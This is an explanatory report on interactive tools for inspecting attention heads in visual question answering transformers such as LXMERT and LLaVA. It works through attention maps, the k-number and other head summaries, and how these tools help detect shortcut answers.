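# Interactive tools for inspecting attention heads in visual question answering transformers

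## How a visual question answering transformer works and what there is to inspect

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a free-form question about a given image. The neural networks discussed here are transformers, which contain many attention heads. The heads are parallel units that each compute how strongly every piece of the input draws on every other piece. Interactive tools for inspecting attention heads display these inner workings while the network answers a question. The user picks one question and one image (together an instance) and looks through the heads. Some tools also let the user switch heads off and see whether the answer changes.

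### The task and its shortcuts

Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues (2021) introduce the task in *VisQA* with the question "Is the knife in the top part of the photo?", asked about a photograph with a knife in its lower part. The correct answer is "no", but the network they examined answered "yes". To answer properly, a system must connect the word "knife" with one region of the image and compare that region's position with the frame.

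A correct answer is weak evidence that a network has done this work. Most bananas in photographs are yellow, so a network that answers "yellow" to every question about the colour of a banana will score well without using the image. This kind of answer, which comes from regularities in the training data, is called a shortcut.

*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) reports that models overwhelmingly answered "2" to questions beginning "how many", "white" to "what color is" and "yes" to "is the". For *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016), Goyal, Khot and colleagues had already tried to remove this shortcut by collecting pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers, so that no fixed reply could be right for both. Every model they tested did significantly worse on the new set.

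VisQA mainly uses another dataset, *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019), which has 22 million questions about 113,000 images. The questions were generated automatically from scene graphs, which record the objects in an image with their attributes and relations. Each question comes with a functional program that lists the steps to the answer, such as selecting an object and then checking its colour. A tool can use these programs to relate a head's behaviour to the kind of operation a question requires. However, the generated questions are stilted. In *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?*, Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues (2021) caution that template questions are a constrained test and that their conclusions might need further experiments before they extend to natural questions.

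A model can also answer many GQA questions without seeing the image. In *LXMERT*, Tan and Bansal (2019) list a baseline that receives only the question and answers 41.1% correctly. Their model, which also receives the image, reaches 60.3%, and people reach 89.3%. On yes-or-no questions and others with two possible answers, the text-only baseline gets 61.9%.

GQA sorts questions into kinds, so one can count how often each answer occurs for each kind. Jaunet and colleagues infer that the model took a shortcut when it wrongly gives one of the 20% most frequent answers for that kind of question and the right answer is among the 20% least frequent. This criterion misses many shortcuts because it only covers wrong answers. It would not catch a model that answers "yellow" about a yellow banana only because that answer is common.

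Counts like these can show that a model relies on frequent answers, but not why a particular answer went wrong. The object detector may have missed something in the image, the annotators may have recorded a wrong answer, or the transformer may have failed to relate the right word to the right region. Jaunet and colleagues had compared models using statistics over groups of questions and found them too coarse to separate these causes, so they turned to displays of single instances. Their working hypothesis was that attention shows whether a model reasons or takes a shortcut.

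### What one attention head computes

A transformer operates on a list of vectors, one for each token. A token is a word or part of a word in the text, or a region of the image. Each layer updates every vector with information from the others, so the vector for "knife" can come to include information about "top". Attention heads determine how much each vector contributes to the others.

For each token a head computes three projections of its vector *x*: a query, a key and a value. Training fixes the three matrices that produce them. In the account of Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AttentionViz*, the score between tokens *i* and *j* is the dot product of the query of *i* with the key of *j*, divided by the square root of *d*, the length of the key vector. A softmax along the row turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Token *i* then receives the values of all tokens in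 those proportions:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

The matrix of weights α is the head's attention map for that instance. Each row corresponds to a token that receives information, and each column to a token that supplies it.

A small example with invented numbers makes this concrete. Take the tokens "knife", "top" and "photo", and let the keys have four components, so that the divisor is 2. Suppose that the query of "knife" has dot products of 0, 4 and 2 with the keys of "knife", "top" and "photo". Division gives scores of 0, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11, and the weights are therefore 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. With dot products of 2, 0 and 4 for "top", and three equal ones for "photo", the full map looks like this:

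| Receiving token | from "knife" | from "top" | from "photo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "knife" | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| "top" | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| "photo" | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The map isn't symmetric. The token "knife" puts two thirds of its attention weight on "top", while "top" puts only a quarter on "knife". Suppose the values are single numbers, 10 for "top" and 0 for the other two tokens. The head then passes 0.67 × 10 = 6.7 to "knife". The token "photo" has a quarter of the weight in the "knife" row but contributes nothing, because its value is zero. A heatmap of the weights doesn't show this. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their formula describes the weighting between pairs of tokens and leaves out the information that flows between them.

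A second head in the same layer has its own three matrices and will usually produce a different map. If its dot products in the "knife" row were all equal, each weight would be one third, and with the same values the head would pass on their average, 3.3. The layer joins the outputs of its heads end to end and mixes them with one more trained matrix. According to Yeh and colleagues, layers use several heads because words can be related in several ways. In a sentence about a brown capybara that is sleeping, "capybara" belongs with "brown" as noun with adjective and with "is" as subject with verb. Training never supervises attention directly, as Kervadec and colleagues stress, so nobody assigns these relations to particular heads, and researchers have to find out afterwards what each head does.

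### LXMERT, from input to answer

The main model in VisQA is LXMERT, which Tan and Bansal designed for tasks that combine images and sentences. It first splits the question into word tokens and adds a CLS marker at the front and a SEP marker at the end. It then turns each token into a vector that encodes the word and its position in the sentence.

An object detector, Faster R-CNN, first processes the image and returns 36 regions, each with a bounding box and a 2,048-number description of its appearance. LXMERT combines the box and the description into one vector per region. Tan and Bansal kept the detector frozen while they trained the transformer, which never receives the pixels. Every head therefore depends on what the detector found. If the detector returns no box for a knife in the image, no head can attend to a region for that knife.

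Nine language layers then process the words, and five vision layers separately process the image regions. Five cross-modal layers follow, which combine the two streams. In each cross-modal layer, words first attend to regions and regions attend to words. The layer then applies self-attention within each stream, followed by a feed-forward network for each stream.

At the end, a small two-layer network takes the final vector of the CLS token and scores a fixed list of answers that were frequent in training. LXMERT outputs the highest-scoring answer rather than composing its own. For pre-training, Tan and Bansal used 9,500 candidate answers, which covered roughly 90% of the questions in their three question datasets.

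That pre-training used 9.18 million pairs of images and sentences. The researchers hid 15% of the words and image regions at random and trained the network to restore them. In their example, the hidden word "carrot" is hard to guess from the sentence but easy to guess from the picture, so the task trains the network to link the two. They also trained it to detect mismatched pairs and answer questions.

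Jaunet and colleagues ran most of their analysis on a small variant with the same layers but 4 heads per block instead of 12, and vectors of 128 numbers instead of 768. Kervadec and colleagues report that it has 26 million parameters, about an eighth of the full model's 212 million. The small model scored 56.8% on the same GQA test split, slightly below the full model's 59.6%. It also relies on frequent answers. On a version of the test that separates questions with frequent answers from those with rare ones, it got 54.7% of the first group right and 47.5% of the second.

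The number of attention maps follows from the architecture. The language layers contribute 9 blocks of heads and the vision layers 5. Each of the 5 cross-modal layers contributes 4 blocks: two for attention across the streams and two for self-attention within them. With 4 heads in a block,

(9 + 5 + 5 × 4) × 4 = 34 × 4 = 136,

which is the figure that Jaunet and colleagues give. The same sum for the full model with 12 heads is 34 × 12 = 408. Kervadec and colleagues speak of 80 "cross-attention heads" in the small model. That agrees with the count only if the term takes in all 20 blocks of the cross-modal layers, self-attention included; the heads that actually connect words with regions number 40.

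The knife question has 13 tokens if every word stays whole and one counts the question mark, CLS and SEP. With 36 regions, the maps for this one instance divide up as follows:

| What draws on what | Maps, small model | Maps, full model | Rows × columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words on words | 56 | 168 | 13 × 13 |
| Regions on regions | 40 | 120 | 36 × 36 |
| Words on regions | 20 | 60 | 13 × 36 |
| Regions on words | 20 | 60 | 36 × 13 |
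| Total | 136 | 408 | |

For a ten-word question, the 136 maps contain about 80,000 weights, too many to read one by one. Eight of the small model's heads cannot affect the answer, whatever their maps look like. These heads, four that attend across the streams and four that attend within the vision stream, update the image regions in the last cross-modal layer. By then the words have taken information from the image for the last time, and the answer comes from the CLS token on the language side.

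### Two streams, one stream, and language models with image input

LXMERT is a two-stream model, in which words and image regions have separate layers and meet only at defined points. In a single-stream model, words and image tokens enter the same layers as one sequence. One example is KD-VLP, which *VL-InterpreT* (Aflalo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses for its case study. Each head in KD-VLP computes one square attention map over all tokens, which *VL-InterpreT* divides into four parts: word-to-word, image-to-image, word-to-image and image-to-word.

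Jaunet and colleagues report that experts find two-stream models easier to interpret, because the self-attention of each stream can be viewed separately, and that these models perform about as well as single-stream ones. In a cross-modal head of LXMERT, a two-stream model, the softmax makes each word's weights over the 36 image regions sum to 1, even if no region is relevant. In a single-stream model, nearly all of a word's weight can go to other words, so a faint image heatmap may mean that the head barely uses the image for that word.

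Most current systems are large vision-language models (LVLMs), which are language models that receive image patches as extra input tokens and generate their answer as text. According to *Gaze Heads* (2026), developers usually start with a trained language model and fine-tune it to take in image tokens as well as text, and the resulting model has more than a thousand attention heads. A vision encoder, rather than an object detector, processes the image before it reaches the transformer, and the model can give answers that aren't on a fixed list.

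There is no single CLS vector to inspect either, because the model generates one token at a time and each new token has its own row of attention weights. In a text decoder, a token also can't attend to later tokens. When the image patches come before the question in the input, as they often do, no information can pass from the question to the patches. Such a model therefore has no counterpart to the half of LXMERT's cross-modal attention that carries information from the question to the image.

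### Naming the two directions

This report names heads by the direction in which information flows. A vision-to-language head moves information from image regions to words. In its attention matrix, the rows are words, which supply the queries, and the columns are regions. A language-to-vision head moves information from words to regions, so its rows are regions and its columns are words. The literature is less consistent in how it labels heads, for example vision-to-language heads.

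| Source | Label | Possible confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Jaunet and colleagues | vl | None: the letters follow the flow |
| Tan and Bansal | L→R | The arrow runs from the words that send the query to the regions, against the flow |
| Kervadec and colleagues | L←V | The arrow follows the flow, but the text and a caption give opposite labels to the same set of heads |
| Aflalo and colleagues | V2L | A gloss on the label contradicts the explanation after it |

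Aflalo and colleagues first define V2L as the dependency of the visual tokens on the text, which is the language-to-vision direction, but then say that its queries come from text and its keys from image tokens, which is the reverse. The safe way to determine the direction is always to check which side supplies the queries, because that side receives the information. In papers on LVLMs, "query" can also mean the question that the user types.

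### The tools

VisQA (2021), a collaboration between specialists in visual analytics and VQA, is meant to help model builders judge whether an answer came from reasoning or from a shortcut. It runs LXMERT and its small variants on GQA, with about 1,500 instances ready to load, and shows all the model's heads on one screen. Users can also flatten the attention of chosen heads, type new questions and rerun the model.

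Aflalo and colleagues, most of them at Intel Labs and Microsoft Research, released VL-InterpreT, which displays attention maps and hidden states that the user has saved beforehand. The published version has 100 saved examples and shows KD-VLP on two question answering benchmarks. Besides heatmaps, the tool plots how the vectors of words and image patches move closer together or apart from layer to layer. Aflalo and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, it is the first interactive tool for interpreting multimodal transformers, but VisQA, which appeared a year earlier, is also a tool of this kind.

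Yeh and colleagues built AttentionViz (2023) because they were dissatisfied with systems, including VisQA, in which an analyst must go through inputs one at a time to verify what a head does. AttentionViz plots a head's queries and keys from many inputs in one shared space. They applied it to the text models BERT and GPT-2 and to the image model ViT, but not to a model that combines text and images.

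*LVLM-Interpret* (Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024) brought this kind of inspection to language models with image input. It provides a chat interface to LLaVA, an openly available model of this type. After each reply, the user can view raw attention, relevancy maps that estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a generated word, and causal graphs that propose which image tokens a word depended on. In the paper's case study, LLaVA was given the same picture of a garbage truck each time and affirmed that the door was open or that it was closed, depending on how the question was phrased. The relevancy scores for those words were higher for the text than for the image. Shortcuts, or something close to them, apparently also occur in larger models than the ones in which researchers first studied them.

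The newest of these tools, *HeadVis*, handles text only. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) published it in May at the AI developer Anthropic, with case studies on the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 and a public demonstration that also covers Google's Gemma 3. HeadVis starts from a single head and gathers the passages where that head is most active from a large body of text, along with measures of what the head responds to and what it passes on. A month later, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that the interpretability site Neuronpedia offered the tool for 37 models and more than 36,000 heads.

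## From an overview of all heads to a single attention map

Even the small LXMERT variant produces 136 attention maps for every instance, so a tool has to help the user find the few that are worth reading. Jaunet and colleagues followed visualisation researcher Ben Shneiderman's maxim: overview first, zoom and filter, then details on demand. VisQA's overview is a diagram of the model, with the image and question on the left and the predicted answers on the right. Each attention head appears at its place in the diagram as a small rectangle, whose colour encodes one number summarising the head's whole map. For a vision-to-language head and the 13-token knife question, that number summarises 13 × 36 = 468 weights.

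### The k-number

VisQA colours a head according to how widely it spreads its attention. For each row of the map, the tool finds the smallest number of tokens that together hold 90% of the weight and divides it by the number of tokens in the row. The result is the row's k-number. If $\alpha_{i(1)}, \alpha_{i(2)}, \dots$ are the weights of row *i* from largest to smallest, and the row has *N* of them, then

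$$k_i = \min\Big\{m : \sum_{r=1}^{m} \alpha_{i(r)} \ge 0.9\Big\}, \qquad \text{k-number} = 100\% \times \frac{k_i}{N}$$

If a row of ten tokens has weights of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.08, and 0.01 for each of the other seven, the two largest weights add up to 0.85 and the three largest to 0.93. It therefore takes three of the ten tokens to reach 90%, and the k-number is 30%. In a uniform row, every token has a weight of 0.10, so it takes nine tokens to reach 90%. The k-number is then 90%, the highest possible value for a row of ten.

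The measure comes from *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020), which studied text-only models. The paper proved that the attention formula is the same as the update rule of a modern Hopfield network, a memory that retrieves stored patterns from an approximate cue. In a transformer, the keys are the stored patterns and the query is the cue. If the query resembles one key and that key is well separated from the rest, nearly all the weight goes to it and the head retrieves a single pattern. If the keys are hard to tell apart, the weights are almost equal and the head returns something close to an average of all the patterns. In intermediate cases, a group of similar keys shares the weight, and *k* measures the size of that group.

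Ramsauer and colleagues computed *k* for each token in pre-trained versions of the text model BERT, over many input sequences. They took the median for each head and sorted the heads into four classes, with boundaries at 1/32, 1/8 and 1/2 of the number of tokens. Many heads in the first layers had a *k* of more than half the tokens. They concluded that these heads mostly average and that a simpler averaging operation could replace them. The most focused heads were common in the middle layers, while most heads in the last layers had a *k* between 1/32 and 1/8 of the tokens.

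VisQA applies the measure to one instance at a time, so a head's colour can change when the user picks another question. The tool also plots how a head's k-number varies over the whole dataset. The colour scale has four bands, with upper limits of 12, 25, 50 and 99%. Jaunet and colleagues chose steps that roughly double to make the most focused heads stand out, because they wanted users to examine the heads below 12% first. Users can also click a colour in the legend to select all the heads in that band.

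According to Jaunet and colleagues, this scale follows the earlier work on BERT, but it is divided differently. The BERT boundaries are at about 3, 12.5 and 50 percent. VisQA has no boundary near 3 percent and adds one at 25 percent, so its most focused band combines two of the BERT classes. The lowest BERT boundary, 1/32, would be of little use for inputs this short, because only a *k* of 1 would fall below it in a row of 36 regions, and no *k* would in a row of 13 words.

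The k-number is a percentage of a small number of tokens, so the same colour can represent rather different behaviour. For each band, the table shows how many tokens may hold 90% of the weight in a row over 36 image regions and in a row over the 13 tokens of the knife question.

| Band | Row over 36 regions (vision-to-language head) | Row over 13 words (language-to-vision head) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 12% | 1 to 4 | 1 |
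| 12 to 25% | 5 to 8 | 2 or 3 |
| 25 to 50% | 9 to 17 | 4 to 6 |
| 50 to 99% | 18 to 33 | 7 to 12 |

A word can divide its attention among four regions and still count as highly focused, but a region qualifies only if it puts 90% of its attention on a single word. For shorter questions, no head that distributes attention over the words can fall in the lowest band, which users are supposed to examine first. For example, "Is the train blue?" has seven tokens, including the question mark, CLS and SEP, so a single token is already 14% of the total, which exceeds the band's limit under the published definition.

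The 90% threshold also makes the k-number sensitive to small weights. Suppose a word puts 90% of its attention on one of 36 regions. Its k-number is 1/36, or 3%. If it puts 80% there and divides the remaining 20% evenly among the other 35 regions, reaching 90% takes another 18 regions. The k-number rises to 19/36, or 53%, and the row falls in the most diffuse band, although most people would call it focused. Yet weights of 0.31, 0.30 and 0.29 give the same *k* of 3 as weights of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.08.

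### From rows to a head

A map has many rows, and VisQA needs one colour. The tool therefore combines the k-numbers of the rows by taking their minimum, median or maximum, and the user decides which. The choice can change the picture completely. Here are three invented vision-to-language heads for the knife question, each with 13 rows:

| Rows of the head | Minimum | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
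| One word focused on 2 regions, twelve words uniform | 6% | 92% | 92% |
| Seven words focused on 2 regions, six words uniform | 6% | 6% | 92% |
| All thirteen words spread evenly over 10 regions | 25% | 25% | 25% |

If the one focused word in the top row of the table is "knife", this is the head the user is looking for, but the median gives it the same colour as a head that attends to everything equally. Jaunet and colleagues made the choice adjustable because a median hides the focused rows when they make up fewer than half of the total. The minimum reveals the head, but it also reveals a head whose only focused row belongs to the question mark. The maximum is the strictest setting, because one diffuse row makes the whole head look diffuse.

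None of the settings takes into account which tokens receive the weight. If all 36 regions in a language-to-vision head put 95% of their attention on the question mark, every row has a *k* of 1, and the head falls in the most focused band whatever the user selects. Yet it sends nearly the same information to every region and doesn't link any word with a particular object. A measure of spread also can't show whether a focused head contributes more to the answer than a diffuse one.

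### Measuring how much attention crosses between text and image

Aflalo and colleagues summarise each head by how much attention passes between kinds of tokens. For every head of KD-VLP, VL-InterpreT averages the weights in one of the four parts of the square attention map, such as the part in which words attend to image patches. It displays the averages in a grid with a row for each layer and a cell for each head, plus a column for each layer's mean.

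The map is split into parts because the average over the full map is the same for every head, while the average over a part can differ. For an input with 20 words and 100 patches, the map has 120 rows that each sum to 1, so the full average is always 1/120. If 60% of the words' attention in one head goes to the image, the average weight in that part is 0.6/100 = 0.006. If only 5% does, the average is 0.0005.

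The same summary would be useless for the cross-modal heads of LXMERT, a two-stream model, because the average weight in a vision-to-language map is always 1/36. Only the distribution of attention can vary in these maps, and the k-number is suited to measuring it.

Users can combine either the two cross-modal parts or the two within-modality parts into one score. They can also exclude certain tokens. One option averages the attention between image patches but leaves out each patch's attention to itself and its neighbours, so a head that only connects adjacent patches gets a low score. In the case study, Aflalo and colleagues looked for the head with the highest mean cross-modal attention, which was head 8 in layer 11. The mean is the same whether a head concentrates its attention on one object or spreads the same amount over the whole image, so they still had to open the head's maps to find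 out what it did.

VL-InterpreT also accepts scores that users define. Aflalo and colleagues wrote one to find heads that match a person mentioned in the text with the same person in the image. They used Visual Commonsense Reasoning, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about film scenes in which numbered tags stand for people. A separate segmentation model outlined each person. For every head, the tool then computed the Spearman correlation between this outline and the attention linking the person's tag with each part of the image. This correlation compares rankings, so it is high if the patches inside the outline rank above those outside it in attention.

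On average, the correlation was below 0.1 in the early layers and above 0.5 in the middle and later ones. Layer 8, head 9 scored particularly high, and its heatmap for one tag follows the outline of the woman the tag refers to. The score is more specific evidence than a mean or a k-number because it depends on whether the attention is in the right place.

Ranking the patches discards the size of their attention weights, though, so a head that gives the image only 1% of its attention can score as well as one that gives it 90%. The score also depends on how large the person is in the image. If the outline covers one patch out of ten, a head that ranks this patch first scores at most 0.52, because the other nine patches are tied in the outline but ranked in the attention map. If the outline covers five patches, the best possible score is 0.87. The method also needs an outline, so it only works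 for things that a segmentation model can recognise.

### Summaries for large vision-language models

The grid of heads has since become a common way to display LVLMs, including in research that isn't about interactive tools. *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows the attention heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B as a matrix of 32 layers by 32 heads. The colour of each cell shows the average share of attention that the text tokens put on the image. Most of the image attention comes from a small subset of the 1,024 heads, and the pattern varies from layer to layer.

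Yang and colleagues call a head visually sensitive if its share is more than one standard deviation above the mean of its layer, and visually insensitive if it is more than one standard deviation below. Because these thresholds are relative to the layer, a layer in which every head places almost no attention on the image can still contain "sensitive" heads.

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, argue that the amount of image attention isn't enough and combine it with a measure of spread. They use only one row per head, that of the final token of the question. Let $a_i$ be the weight that this token puts on token *i*, $V$ the set of image tokens and $M$ the number of all tokens. Their image attention ratio $R$ and image attention entropy $H$ are

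$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i \in V} a_i}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} a_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i \in V} \tilde a_i \log \tilde a_i, \quad \text{where } \tilde a_i = \frac{a_i}{\sum_{j \in V} a_j}$$

The image attention ratio divides the average weight on an image token by the average weight on any token. It equals the image's share of the attention multiplied by $M/|V|$, because all the weights sum to 1. With 500 image tokens out of 600, a head with half of its attention on the image has a ratio of 0.5 × 600/500 = 0.6. If a longer prompt brings the total to 1,000 tokens, the same share gives a ratio of 1. Ratios are therefore comparable between heads on one input but not necessarily between inputs.

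The image attention entropy measures how spread out the weights on the image are after they are rescaled to sum to 1. It is 0 if one image token has all the weight and reaches its maximum, log |*V*|, if the weights are uniform. Unlike the k-number, it has no threshold. The row that put 80% of its weight on one region and divided the rest among 35 others has an entropy of 1.21 (with natural logarithms). This is about a third of the maximum of 3.58, so the row counts as fairly focused, although the k-number put it in the most diffuse band.

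The next table compares these summaries on the same four heads, using an invented input with 500 image tokens and 100 others. In each head, the attention that doesn't go to the image goes to a single text token.

| Head | Share on the image | Ratio | Entropy | k-number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on the image, spread evenly over all of it | 0.60 | 0.72 | 6.21 | 70% |
| 60% on the image, on ten patches of the relevant object | 0.60 | 0.72 | 2.30 | 2% |
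| 60% on the image, on ten patches of empty background | 0.60 | 0.72 | 2.30 | 2% |
| 2% on the image, on ten patches of the relevant object | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.2% |

The share and the ratio don't distinguish the head that covers the entire image from the one that picks out the object. The entropy distinguishes these two, but not a head that uses the image heavily from one that barely uses it. The k-number ranks the last head as the most focused because nearly all of its attention is on one text token. No column in the table distinguishes attention on the relevant object from attention on the empty background.

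Peng and colleagues look for heads with a high ratio and a low entropy. They keep the half with the highest ratio, then choose those with the lowest entropy divided by ratio. They also found a close linear relation between the two measures in five models, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99, and present it as support for their criterion. But the correlation is positive, so heads that attend more to the image usually spread their attention more widely over it. The heads they want are exceptions to this trend, and with correlations this high there can't be many of them.

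To check that these exceptions attend to the right place, Peng and colleagues used a third measure, which divides the average weight on the image tokens in the region that contains the answer by the average weight on all image tokens. A value above 1 means that the head favours the relevant region. The heads they selected had high values, and in every model they tested, the values were higher for questions that the model answered correctly. The measure requires the relevant region to be marked in advance. Their dataset, TextVQA, comes with boxes that mark it, but these are not available when a user uploads a photograph and types a new question.

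Heads often focus on the wrong region. Peng and colleagues observed that many heads concentrate on the same uninformative tokens in a given image, for example in the top left corner. These tokens are known as attention sinks. A head focused on a sink has low entropy and a low k-number, so an overview that highlights focused heads will highlight it too.

Yang and colleagues found something similar at the level of layers. They averaged over 100 photographs and compared each layer's attention over the image with two reference patterns, one from the visually sensitive heads in the middle layers and one from the insensitive heads in the first layer. In the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the sensitive heads concentrated on the regions relevant to the task. Towards the last layers, attention became less like this pattern and more like the uninformative pattern of the first layer. Some of the late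 layers still had lower entropy than the middle ones, so a user who chose layers only by how focused their attention was would have opened the wrong ones first. The researchers attribute the drift to linguistic biases that override the visual evidence, but the correlations alone don't establish the cause.

### Opening one map

When the user selects a head, VisQA draws its attention map as a matrix in which each cell is one weight, colored from beige (0) to brown (1). In a language-to-vision map, the rows are image regions, labeled by the object detector, and the columns are the words of the question. The user can read along a row to see which words a region attends to, or down a column to see which regions attend to a word. Only the rows sum to 1. If every region put 90% of its attention on "shorts", that column would sum to more than 32.

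Text-only tools such as BertViz and Seq2Seq-Vis usually draw attention as lines between two lists of tokens. For the knife question, a complete drawing of one cross-modal head would have 468 crossing lines. Jaunet and colleagues preferred a matrix because its cells don't overlap. Seq2Seq-Vis reduces clutter by hiding the weakest lines, which Jaunet and colleagues concede could save space on larger inputs. But hiding lines also removes information. If a model gives the wrong answer, the user may need to see that a region received almost no attention, and with its line hidden, that region looks the same as one the detector never found.

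The fixed colour scale makes maps comparable, since a given shade of brown means the same weight in every head, but it also makes diffuse maps hard to read. In a uniform row over 36 regions, each weight is about 0.03, and a region with twice that weight is still almost beige. A pale row may therefore look like a lack of attention, although its weights add up to the same total as those in a row with one dark cell.

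A matrix also omits the layout of the image. It lists the 36 regions without showing whether one is above another or whether two overlap. When the user hovers over a row, column or cell, VisQA draws the corresponding bounding box and its label on the photograph. This also lets the user check the detector, for example by seeing whether a box labelled "woman" contains a woman.

When the user selects a head and a word, VL-InterpreT overlays the attention weights on the image as a heatmap. It can also animate the heatmaps for all the words in sequence. When the user selects an image patch instead, the tool highlights words in the text and other patches in the image. The overlay is much easier to read than a matrix, but it shows the connections of only one token at a time, so the user can't see at a glance whether other words produce the same heatmap.

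Aflalo and colleagues demonstrate this with a film scene in which a little girl runs towards a man and a woman in a garden. They opened head 8 in layer 11, the one with the most cross-modal attention. The heatmap for the tag that stands for the girl was concentrated on her, and the heatmap for the word "plants" was concentrated on the plants. When they selected an image patch showing plants, its strongest links to the text were with the CLS token and the word "plants", and most of the other plant regions in the image also lit up. The researchers picked this head because it connects text and image strongly, and the example covers only a few tokens in one scene. It shows that such heads exist, but not how reliably this one matches words with objects.

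An overlay can display either a row or a column of the map, and the two can look quite different, so users need to know which one they are seeing. When Aflalo and colleagues describe the interface, they explain the image heatmap for a word as the contribution of each part of the image to that word, which is a row. In the case study, they describe attention "to" the selected word "from" the image, which would be a column. In the worked example with "knife", "top" and "photo", "knife" put 0.67 of its weight on "top", but "top" put only 0.24 on "knife". A matrix with labelled axes shows both the row and the column.

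### From one cell back to all the heads

In VisQA, a user can click a connection's cell to filter the overview for other heads that contain it. Heads in which that cell has a weight above a threshold keep their size, and the others shrink and fade. If the cell joins the word "train" with a region that shows a train, the user sees where in the model this association occurs. In the small model, only the 40 heads that connect words with regions have such a cell, so the filter selects from at most 40 heads.

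The user can also click a whole row or column, for example to find all the heads that attend strongly to one word. VisQA then combines many weights into one, again offering the minimum, median and maximum. The maximum keeps a head if at least one region attends strongly to the word. The median requires about half of the regions to do so, and the minimum requires all of them.

This search compensates for some weaknesses of the coloured overview. Users can use the k-number to find focused heads, but it doesn't show what those heads focus on. With the filter, they can search for a specific association and find it even in a head whose other rows are diffuse. However, they must know which association to look for, and the filter can miss a head that spreads the association over several overlapping boxes of the same object if no single box exceeds the threshold.

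VisQA can also subtract one map from another. The user saves an instance, loads or types a second one, and presses a button to compare them. The matrix colors then range from dark blue, for attention present only in the saved instance, to brown, for attention present only in the new one. The overview also changes to show the difference for every head.

Jaunet and colleagues tried this with the questions "is the train blue?" and "is the train red?" about the same image. In one language-to-vision head in the second cross-modal layer, image regions attended to the colour word only if they contained that colour. The region with a blue train, for instance, attended to "blue" in one question but not to "red" in the other. This would be hard to notice in either map alone, because strong attention to a colour word could simply mean that the head attends to adjectives. The comparison works only if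 the two questions have the same number of tokens in the same order. Otherwise the columns don't line up, and the subtraction compares unrelated words.

### Selecting words and patches in a language model

LVLM-Interpret, by Ben Melech Stan and colleagues, stores the attention weights of every generated token while the model replies. The user can select one or more words of the reply and view the average attention between them and the image patches for each head and layer. If the reply is "The man's shirt is yellow", the user would naturally select "yellow" to see whether its attention falls on the shirt. Selecting the entire sentence would also average over words such as "the" and "is", which may hide the pattern for "yellow".

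The user can also start from the image by selecting patches, such as those on the shirt, to see how strongly each word of the reply attends to them. The patches come before the reply, so they receive nothing from its words, unlike in LXMERT's language-to-vision direction. Both views show the same block of attention weights from words to patches, one by row and the other by column.

LVLM-Interpret gives an overview of the model with heatmaps of the average attention between the image and the question tokens, and between the image and the answer tokens. Like the averages in VL-InterpreT, these heatmaps show how much attention there is but not where it is focused. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, so even a single generated word has 1,024 rows of weights, and what the user sees depends heavily on which rows they open.

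## Tracing how one answer was reached

Instances with an unusual correct answer are the best place to look for shortcuts, because a shortcut produces an error in them. VisQA therefore ranks its images so that users can find these instances quickly.

### Choosing an instance

VisQA shows its images in a bar across the top of the screen. An image in GQA can have several questions, and Jaunet and colleagues score each image by the ratio of questions with rare answers to questions with frequent answers. An image with six rare-answer questions and two frequent-answer questions scores 3.

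The score depends only on the dataset, so the images appear in the same order whichever model the user loads, and the model may well answer every question about a top-ranked image correctly. The score also applies to whole images, so an image with one rare-answer question and ten frequent-answer questions ranks low, however revealing that one question might be.

After the user picks a question, VisQA lists the model's five highest-scoring answers. Beside them it shows how often each possible answer occurs for this kind of question. The user can use these figures to check whether an answer meets VisQA's criterion for a shortcut.

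The division into frequent and rare answers comes from Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* They built a test set called GQA-OOD ("out-of-distribution"). Red is a common colour for a rose but a rare one for a violet, so they counted answers separately for each small group of questions, such as those about the colour of a rose. GQA's annotations divide the 132,000 questions in its validation set into about 37,000 groups.

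They kept only groups with lopsided answers. To measure this, they divided the entropy of a group's answers by the logarithm of the number of possible answers, which gives 1 if all answers are equally common, and discarded groups that scored 0.9 or more. If $|a_i|$ is the number of questions with answer *i* and $\mu(a)$ is the average number per answer in the group, then answer *i* is rare if

$$|a_i| \le 1.2\,\mu(a)$$

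Suppose a group has 100 questions, of which 60 have the answer "white", 20 "black", 10 "brown", 5 "red" and 5 "blue". Its normalised entropy is 0.72, so it stays in the test set. The average is 20 questions per answer, and the limit for a rare answer is 24. "White" is therefore frequent and the other four answers are rare, even though "black" is the answer to a fifth of the questions. In the validation part of GQA-OOD, 33,882 questions have frequent answers and 17,163 have rare ones.

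VisQA borrows the idea but counts the 20% most frequent answers as frequent and the 20% least frequent as rare. If these percentages refer to the different answers in a group, then "white" is frequent in the example, either "red" or "blue" is rare, and the remaining answers are neither. A rare answer in VisQA is therefore usually rarer than one in GQA-OOD.

### The knife question

In VisQA's main case study, the small LXMERT variant wrongly answers "yes" to "Is the knife in the top part of the photo?", with more than 95% confidence. The error doesn't fit the usual criterion for a shortcut, a frequent wrong answer in place of a rare correct one, even though it looks like a shortcut. For similar questions, "no" is correct 67% of the time and "yes" 33%, so a model that always gave the more common answer would have been right.

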